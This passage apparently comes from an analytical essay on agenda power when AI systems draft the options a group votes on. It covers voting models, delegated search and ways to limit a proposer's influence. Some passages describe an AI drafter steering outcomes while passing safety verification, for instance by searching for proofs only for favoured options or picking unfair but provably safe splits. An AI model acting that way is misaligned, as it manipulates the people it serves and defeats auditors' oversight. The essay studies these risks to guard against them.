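Each extra unit of default reduces Ann's share by two units under unanimity, because the drafter has to satisfy both Ben and Cara, and by one unit under majority rule. With a default of 30, Ann can therefore get at most 40 under unanimity, but a majority can still give her 70 and Cara nothing.

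An auditor would find a valid proof of safety for every split in the table, and also for 34, 33, 33. Each proof covers a single option, and the specification doesn't address whether the drafter picked that option fairly from the others.

The drafter does even better with two rounds. Suppose everyone expects that if the first proposal fails, the final one will be 90, 10, 0. The drafter first proposes 89, 10, 1. Cara votes yes because she would otherwise get nothing. The drafter then proposes 99, 0, 1, which Ann and Cara pass. Under unanimity, the extra round wouldn't help Ann, because Ben and Cara can each reject anything less than 10.

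A drafter whose proposal wins unanimous approval may still have had a choice of proposals. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* points out that a random mixture of two AI models may be acceptable to everyone even if neither model is. Suppose one model scores 90 for performance and causes 8 failures per 1,000 requests, while another scores 40 and causes 1. Ann insists on a score of at least 60, and Ben on no more than 5 failures. Neither model satisfies both of them, but a mixture that sends between 40% and 57% of requests to the stronger model does. The drafter can propose any share in that range, and Ann and Ben will both approve.

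### A proof that nobody loses

A specification could go beyond physical safety and require that a policy leave no stakeholder worse off than the default. That would address the problem in Ali, Mihm and Siga's cherry-picking model, where a responder who can't judge proposals turns down most of them, including many that would help her.

In their eight-policy example, where a policy is worth *x* to the proposer and 2 − *x* to the responder, the proposer averages 0.58. If every proposal came with a proof that it doesn't harm the responder, she could always accept. The proposer would then choose the largest *x* no greater than 2, and his average would rise to about 1.47, while the responder would average about 0.53.

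She gains too, since without the proof she gets nothing in most cases. But the proposer takes nearly three-quarters of the joint benefit, and with more policies to choose from he would take almost all of it. The guarantee puts her in the position of Romer and Rosenthal's median voter, who is sure to do no worse than the default but can expect little more.

### Steering among safe options

Verification limits how far a setter can lead a group. In the three-vote example, the chair moved the council from the plan at (5, 2.89) to a policy at (−4.8, 14.1) that all three councillors liked less. If a specification excluded every policy more than 6 units from the original plan, the verifier would reject the chair's last two proposals, and the path would end after one vote.

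The chair can still propose (5, −2.8) and then (10, 0), which are 5.7 and 5.8 units from the original plan. Both are safe and both pass, and (10, 0) is Ben's ideal point. Similar paths lead to Ann's and Cara's ideal points, so the chair still decides which councillor gets exactly what they want. A limit of 3 units would rule out all three ideal points, but there may be no safety reason to set the limit that low.

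Whoever draws the line therefore has agenda power. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that any safety boundary changes which viewpoints a system can represent. It recommends that researchers report what they constrain, who defines the constraint and whether it suppresses some populations more than others.

Stakeholders who set risk limits together face the same voting problems. If they choose a single limit, the median voter's favourite beats the alternatives. But ARIA is also interested in societal risk curves, which nuclear and aviation regulators use to show how often accidents of different sizes may happen. Setting separate limits for accidents that kill at least one, ten and a hundred people is a decision on three issues, and a setter who can adapt her proposals can then almost always get the outcome she wants, given enough rounds.

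The default can affect the specification too. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, which requires someone to decide what "doing nothing" means. If a policy may add at most one percentage point to that risk, a policy with a 5% chance of harm fails when doing nothing carries a 2% risk but passes when doing nothing carries a 4% risk.

A drafter can also act as a gatekeeper less visibly, through its search for proofs, because an option reaches the menu only after someone finds a proof that it is safe. Ammann describes leaving the hard work of finding proofs to AI and keeping the checker small and trustworthy. The checker can catch a false proof, but it can't detect a safe option that the AI never tried to prove. A drafter could search hard for proofs of Ann's favourite splits and hardly at all for the others, and every option on its list would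 still be safe. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, and says people must therefore audit these carefully, but an audit of those alone would miss a biased search.

### Does AI drafting concentrate power?

Lazar and Manuali make the broadest case against giving language models a part in formal decisions. They think a procedure for settling conflicts should be fair, simple, secure, transparent and open to challenge, and that a majority vote with protections for minorities meets this standard but a language model does not. Nobody can inspect how a model reaches a result, running it again might give a different one, and people with a stake in the outcome could manipulate it with adversarial text. The losers would then have little reason to accept the result, whereas the losers of a vote can see that they were outnumbered.

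This argument applies most directly to a model that makes the decision. If a model only drafts the options and people vote on them, the losers can still count the votes, but they can't see why those options were on the list. The councillors' two lists of budget packages show how much the result can depend on which options are listed. Human chairs also choose options for reasons that nobody can inspect, so an AI drafter has to be compared with the chair or staff it replaces. Lazar and Manuali hold computational tools to a higher standard than people, because people can be held accountable for their errors and can't repeat the same bias across so many decisions.

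They also doubt that AI drafting would widen the choice, which is the main benefit supporters expect. In their view, an open political debate already produces enough proposals, and compromise fails because interests conflict. They suspect that AI-written statements win support partly by being vague. Anthis and colleagues' results fit that suspicion. When their agents discussed rules for swarms of AI agents in open-ended text, they agreed so quickly that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. They disagreed only when they had to divide a budget. These agents were simulated people, so the result is better evidence about the software than about the public.

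Lazar and Manuali's doubt about wider menus assumes that many people can put forward proposals. If they can, an AI drafter adds little to the menu and can't keep much off it. But if one system writes all the proposals, open debate doesn't correct its omissions unless someone can get a rival text onto the ballot.

The case for AI drafting starts from the difficulty of writing a proposal. A national budget or a safety standard takes expert staff, whom most of the people affected don't have. If anyone can produce a competent draft in minutes, a chair or ministry loses part of its advantage. Anthis and colleagues hope that agents will let people contribute to more discussions, including technical ones they couldn't easily join themselves. In their study of 746 people, participants preferred having an agent speak for them to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, though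 most liked speaking for themselves best. The agents closed 82% of the gap between the single AI and speaking for oneself in fairness ratings, and 68% in satisfaction ratings. But participants had no way to tell whether any of the three processes had steered the result.

Adding drafters doesn't necessarily remove agenda power. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each have an AI drafter, and their three drafts go to a series of pairwise votes.

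| Draft | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Ben's | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Cara's | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Ben's draft beats Ann's, Cara's beats Ben's, and Ann's beats Cara's, each by two votes to one. All three are safe and efficient. If the members vote sincerely, the draft that enters last wins, so whoever orders the votes now has the power that the drafter had. An equal split from a fourth drafter would beat all three, but some other plan would beat it, as is true of any division of a fixed sum. Competition works better when the options lie on a single line, such as the size of one budget, because a draft at the median voter's ideal beats every other.

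Some AI drafters may also have more influence than others. In Anthis and colleagues' budget experiment, agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than agents running on any of the other four models, and those on Mistral Large had less. The gaps were smaller among five models from Google's Gemini family. People with a better model, or better advice on how to instruct it, could therefore have more influence even if everyone has a drafter.

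## What reduces the power of whoever drafts the options?

The simplest way to weaken a monopoly proposer is to let others propose too. Under an open rule, any member may propose an amendment before the final vote. The library director then loses her advantage, because Ben can propose his favourite budget of 40, which no other budget beats.

An open rule reduces the drafter's power less when a group decides several issues or divides money, because the result may depend on who moves the last amendment. The rule can also keep a proposal from reaching a vote. The committee that wanted a budget of 60 preferred to keep a default of 70 because it expected members to amend its bill down to 40. Members who can't write a workable alternative gain little from the right to amend.

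### Choosing between proposing and voting

Gersbach (2025), in *Propose or Vote*, describes a procedure in which anybody may propose, but only by giving up their vote:

1. Each member decides whether to propose or to vote.
2. Each proposer submits one proposal.
3. A single proposal takes effect without a vote. If there are several, a random draw picks two, and the members who did not propose choose between them by majority.
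4. If nobody proposes, a random member's ideal point becomes the outcome.

In the model, the options lie on a line, members know one another's ideal points, and a member's loss grows with the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal point. If the number of members is odd, there is an equilibrium in which only the median member makes a proposal, which is their own ideal point.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara want budgets of 30, 40 and 50, and anyone who proposes a budget loses their vote. Ben proposes 40, and the other two keep their votes. Cara wouldn't gain by also proposing 50, because Ann would then be the only voter left and would choose 40. If Ben didn't propose, the budget would be drawn at random from 30, 40 and 50, and he prefers a certain 40.

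With an even number of members, a worse equilibrium can appear. Suppose four members have ideal budgets of 10, 20, 80 and 90, and the members at 10 and 90 propose their ideal budgets. The other two split their votes, so a coin toss chooses between 10 and 90, although three of the four members prefer 20 to 10. The member at 20 can't fix this by proposing 20, because the member at 80 would then be the only voter, and 90 would win whenever the draw included it, which happens two times out of three.

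Gersbach's remedy is to add an artificial voter whenever the number of members is even, and to put all the proposals through a series of pairwise votes. In the only equilibrium, the median member alone then makes a proposal. But the artificial voter never proposes. If its ideal point falls between 20 and 80 in this example, it is the median, so the median can't make the proposal that the theorem requires. Its ideal point would also decide a vote between 20 and 80, giving whoever set that point a new form of agenda power.

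Gersbach knows of no institution that uses the full procedure. The nearest parallels are offices that separate the right to propose from the right to vote. The Speaker of the British House of Commons, for example, may propose procedural motions but votes only to break a tie.

### Random proposers

Another approach is to let everybody vote but choose the proposer at random. In *Voting with Random Proposers*, a group fixes the number of rounds in advance. In each round, a randomly chosen member proposes a policy, and the whole group votes between it and the current policy. The winner becomes the current policy for the next round, and the winner of the last round takes effect.

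Suppose the council uses two rounds and draws Cara first. If she proposes a budget of 50 and it passes, the second proposer is equally likely to be Ann, Ben or Cara, so the final budget is equally likely to be 30, 40 or 50. If she proposes 40 instead, it passes and stays in place, because no other budget beats the median voter's favourite.

| Cara's first proposal | Possible final budgets | Cara's average distance from 50 | Cara's average squared distance |
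|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30, 40, 50 | 10 | 167 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 100 |

If Cara's loss were proportional to distance, she would be indifferent. The model instead uses squared distance, which gives large losses extra weight, so she proposes 40 to protect herself against Ann. The director did not need this protection because she knew that she alone would propose.

The theorem covers a very large electorate with a publicly known distribution of ideal points that isn't too lopsided. Before the last round, every proposer offers the median voter's favourite, unless the proposer and the current policy are both extreme and on the same side of the median. With *T* rounds, the median's favourite wins with probability at least 1 − (½)ᵀ⁻¹, which is about 97% for six rounds. Two rounds are enough to guarantee that it wins if even the most extreme voter prefers it to a random draw from all voters' ideal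 points. These results hold whether or not voters look ahead.

A lopsided group can end up with a budget far from what most members want. Suppose the members' ideal budgets are 5, 10 and 80, and the current budget is 90. If the member who wants 80 proposes first, she would rather keep the budget high and hope for another turn than settle for 10. With two rounds, the group ends up with a budget of 80 one time in nine.

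The restriction to a single issue matters more. If the three districts in the power-grid example reach the last round with a default of 10 units each, the last proposer still takes 90 of the 100 units. Each district gets a third on average, but the actual split is as unequal as it would be under a permanent proposer. The paper leaves the procedure's behaviour in majority cycles to future research.

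The procedure also requires ordinary members to write proposals. The paper suggests that a citizens' assembly could draw two groups of citizens by lot, have each draft a proposal, and then vote between the two proposals.

### Do several AI drafters compete?

AI systems could make that drafting easier, and a group could ask several of them for rival texts. *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Hajiaghayi, Rezaei and Shin, 2023) studies when rival proposers help the person choosing. In its model, each proposer has a fixed set of solutions, offers one or more of them, and gains only if the chooser picks one of them.

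Suppose drafter A has two plans, worth 90 and 60 to the council, and prefers the one worth 60. Without a rival, A offers the plan it prefers. If drafter B can offer a plan worth 70, A has to offer the plan worth 90 to win. In general, when drafters know one another's plans, the chooser gets at least the value of the second-best drafter's best plan. A weak rival therefore helps little, since A could still win with the plan worth 60 if B's best plan were worth 30.

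When proposers don't know one another's solutions, the result depends on stronger conditions. The proposers must be alike, and a solution's value to them must be unrelated to its value to the chooser. Hajiaghayi and colleagues construct a case that doesn't meet these conditions and has an equilibrium in which every proposer offers the solution that is worst for the chooser.

Two drafters built on the same model might compete hard over the ideas they share, since either could offer the plan worth 90. But competition can't produce a compromise that neither of them would write. Using different models may not help much. On *Habermolt*, the opinions of agents hosted outside the platform, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, had an average similarity of 0.747, almost the same as the 0.745 for the platform's own agents. (These were opinions written for users, not proposals, and only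 107 came from outside agents.)

The theory also assumes that a proposer loses when a rival wins. Three copies of one model have a reason to outbid one another if they work for different people, but even three different models have none if they work for the same operator with the same instructions. So a group that wants competition should consider who instructs the drafters before considering which models they run on.

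### Better defaults and vetoes

A better default limits what a single proposer can take, as the power-grid example showed. But somebody has to choose the default, and one that treats everyone well is close to a solution to the original problem.

Giving every member a veto stops Ali and colleagues' adaptive setter, but it also protects a bad default. Suppose the grid's old controller gives Ann's district 90 units and Ben's and Cara's 5 each. Ben and Cara could pass an equal split under majority rule, but under unanimity Ann can block any plan that gives her district less than 90.

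Vetoes also reward holdouts. Suppose the default is 10 units each and somebody proposes an equal split. Cara can refuse and demand 80, since Ann and Ben would still get 10 each, no less than under the default. Ann and Ben can make the same threat. If the members bargain among themselves, the advantage may pass from the drafter to whoever is most willing to let the talks fail.

### Standards set in advance

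A group that can't write its own options can still announce what it will accept. When companies want to merge, for instance, they look for a way to structure the deal, and a competition regulator approves or rejects what they propose. Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, work out how much a decision-maker loses by leaving the search to someone with different interests.

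In one model, a drafter finds several possible solutions and proposes one to a council, which never sees the others. The council announces beforehand that it will accept only proposals worth more to it than some minimum. If it sets this minimum well, it gets on average at least half of what it would have got by picking its own favourite from all the solutions, however much the drafter's interests differ from its own.

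The proof sets *θ* at the level that the best of the *n* drafts has an even chance of exceeding:

1. Half the time, at least one draft passes. Whichever one the drafter proposes is worth at least *θ*, so this contributes at least *θ*/2 on average.
2. Some drafts are worth more than *θ*. For each of them, there is at least an even chance that no other draft passes, in which case the drafter has to propose it. On average, the council therefore collects at least half of the total amount by which all drafts exceed *θ*.
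3. The best draft is never worth more than *θ* plus that total excess. The two contributions together are therefore at least half of its average value.

For example, suppose the drafter writes five drafts, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the council. The best of the five is worth 83 on average. The table shows what the council gets on average under different standards.

| Standard | Drafter's tastes unrelated to the council's | Drafter's tastes opposite to the council's |
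|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 17 |
| 60 | 74 | 68 |
| 75 | 67 | 65 |
| 87 (used in the proof) | 47 | 47 |

The standard used in the proof rejects everything half the time, so it is not the best one here, but its guarantee holds for any distribution of values. If the drafter's tastes are unrelated to the council's and values vary continuously, a suitable standard secures at least 63%. If the council can also see how much the drafter gains, it can set a higher standard for proposals that benefit the drafter more, and the guarantee rises towards 74.5% as the number of drafts grows.

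The guarantee has several conditions:

- The drafts are independent random draws, and the council knows their distribution and number.
- The council can check what a proposal is worth to it.
- A rejection is worth zero to both sides, and no draft is worth less than that to either.
- The council keeps to its standard.

The last condition may be the hardest to meet. If the standard is 60 and the drafter offers a proposal worth 55, the council would still gain by accepting it, so a drafter who expects the council to give in can ignore the standard.

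An AI drafter also makes the number of drafts easy to change. Suppose the council sets a standard of 60 because it expects five drafts, but the system writes 500. A drafter whose preferences are opposed to the council's can then almost always find a draft worth just over 60 to the council, although the best is worth nearly 100. A council that knew the true number could set the standard at 98 and almost always get a proposal that met it.

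Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model is close to an earlier one by Armstrong and Vickers (2010). In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, a principal decides which projects an agent may choose. Like someone voting on a drafted list, she can verify the features of the chosen project but doesn't know what else was available. Armstrong and Vickers look for the best set of permitted projects under particular assumptions. Hajiaghayi and Shin (2025), in *Algorithmic Delegated Choice*, trace this approach to the economist Bengt Holmström, who found that the agent should get more discretion when the two sides' preferences are closer.

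The guarantee depends on its conditions. In later work, Hajiaghayi and Shin report that no rule can guarantee a fixed share of the best option's value if the council can't check a proposal's value and has to rule options in or out beforehand. They also note that no rule can guarantee such a share from a single drafter if the council doesn't know the distribution.

Search costs can also weaken the guarantee. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that the guarantee of one half still holds in a model where testing is costly for the drafter and each option either works, with a known value, or doesn't. According to *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a later proof shows that no fixed share can be guaranteed in general beyond that case, though sharing the search costs with the drafter can help. *Delegated Online Search* (2022) finds that when *n* options arrive one at a time, every standard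 may secure only a share proportional to 1/*n*, because the drafter keeps waiting for an option he likes better. This matters less when a language model drafts the options, because it can keep all its drafts.

All of these models assume a single principal who knows what she values, but a council has to vote on its standard. As with limits on risk, a setter can steer that vote if the standard combines several issues, such as cost, safety and fairness. The council does at least vote before anyone knows which drafts the standard will exclude.

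### What voters can infer from a proposal

Voters who can't evaluate a proposal may still learn something from the fact that it was made. Lupia (1992), in *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, studies what voters can infer when they know the default but can't see the proposal. Because they can't see it, the proposer is free to offer her own ideal point.

Suppose that putting a proposal on the ballot costs the drafter something, and that she dislikes this cost as much as a library budget 20 units further from her ideal. If the default budget is 40, she won't make a proposal when her ideal is between 20 and 60. So if there is a proposal, voters can infer that it is below 20 or above 60. Ann, Ben and Cara, whose ideals are 30, 40 and 50, all prefer 40 to any such budget, so they can vote no without reading the proposal.

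A trusted endorser can also limit the proposer's power by telling voters whether the proposal is above or below the default. Voters whose ideal is on the other side of the default vote no. If the median voter is among them, the proposer can't get anything she prefers to the default.

Lupia tested the effect of costs in laboratory elections. The "better" option in the table is the one the median voter would have chosen with full information.

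| Condition | Votes consistent with full information | Elections in which the better option won |
|---|---|---|
| No cost, voters can't see the proposal | 67% | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Proposer pays to enter | 73% | 69 of 80 (86%) |
| Full information | 95% | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |

The entry cost improved the results far more than it improved the votes. Part of the gain probably comes from elections that nobody contested. The 80 elections with an entry cost produced only 289 votes, compared with 246 in the 40 without one, so perhaps 33 of the 80 had no vote. By Lupia's definition, the default is automatically the better option in those elections. If all 33 count as successes, the better option won about 77% of the contested elections.

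Evidence on endorsements comes from an exit poll Lupia ran in California in 1988, when voters faced five competing insurance measures. People who knew where the main groups stood but couldn't answer questions about the measures voted much like similar people who could answer them.

The average successful initiative that year cost $755,000 just to reach the ballot. AI drafting reduces the work of writing a proposal, but not of gathering signatures or campaigning. In a committee, where writing may be most of the work, members can infer little about how much a sponsor wanted a proposal that took seconds to produce.

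Publishing an AI drafter's instructions could replace some of this lost information. In Lupia's model, voters who know the proposer's ideal point always pick the better of the two options. But she still proposes her ideal point, because voters can't see whether she has moderated the text. Knowing her aims therefore helps voters reject a bad proposal, but they get a better one only if they can evaluate the text itself.

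### Running the drafting again

Groups rarely know what else a human chair might have proposed. When an AI drafts the options, they can see what else it might have proposed by keeping members' opinions fixed and rerunning the drafting with another model, different instructions or the opinions in a different order. They can then compare the winning options.

The comparison of ten drafting methods in *Habermolt* is close to such a test, although no human group voted on the alternatives.

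The councillors' two lists of library and road packages show what a rerun could reveal. The first list produced (3, 0) and the second (7, 0), each a clear winner on its own list. If the council puts all the packages from both lists together, there is no Condorcet winner:

| Majority choice | Rejected package | Votes for the majority choice |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | (3, 4) | Ann, Ben |
| (3, 4) | (7, 0) | Ann, Cara |
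| (7, 0) | (7, 4) | Ann, Ben |
| (7, 4) | (3, 0) | Ben, Cara |

The council now knows that each winner depended on the list it was chosen from, which it couldn't have learned from either list alone. The comparison doesn't show which package it should choose, and the package at the centre of the triangle, (5, 2.89), is still missing from the options.

Getting the same winner in every rerun is only weak reassurance, because models with the same blind spot would leave out the same compromise. Asking members to add their own options to one of the lists would be a better way to catch such an omission.

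Reruns can also give the operator more power if nobody else sees them. Suppose 5% of the lists a system writes would lead to the operator's favourite outcome. An operator who runs the system 20 times in private has a 64% chance of getting at least one such list, and can present it as the only one the system wrote. The group can prevent this by setting the number of runs beforehand and publishing every list.
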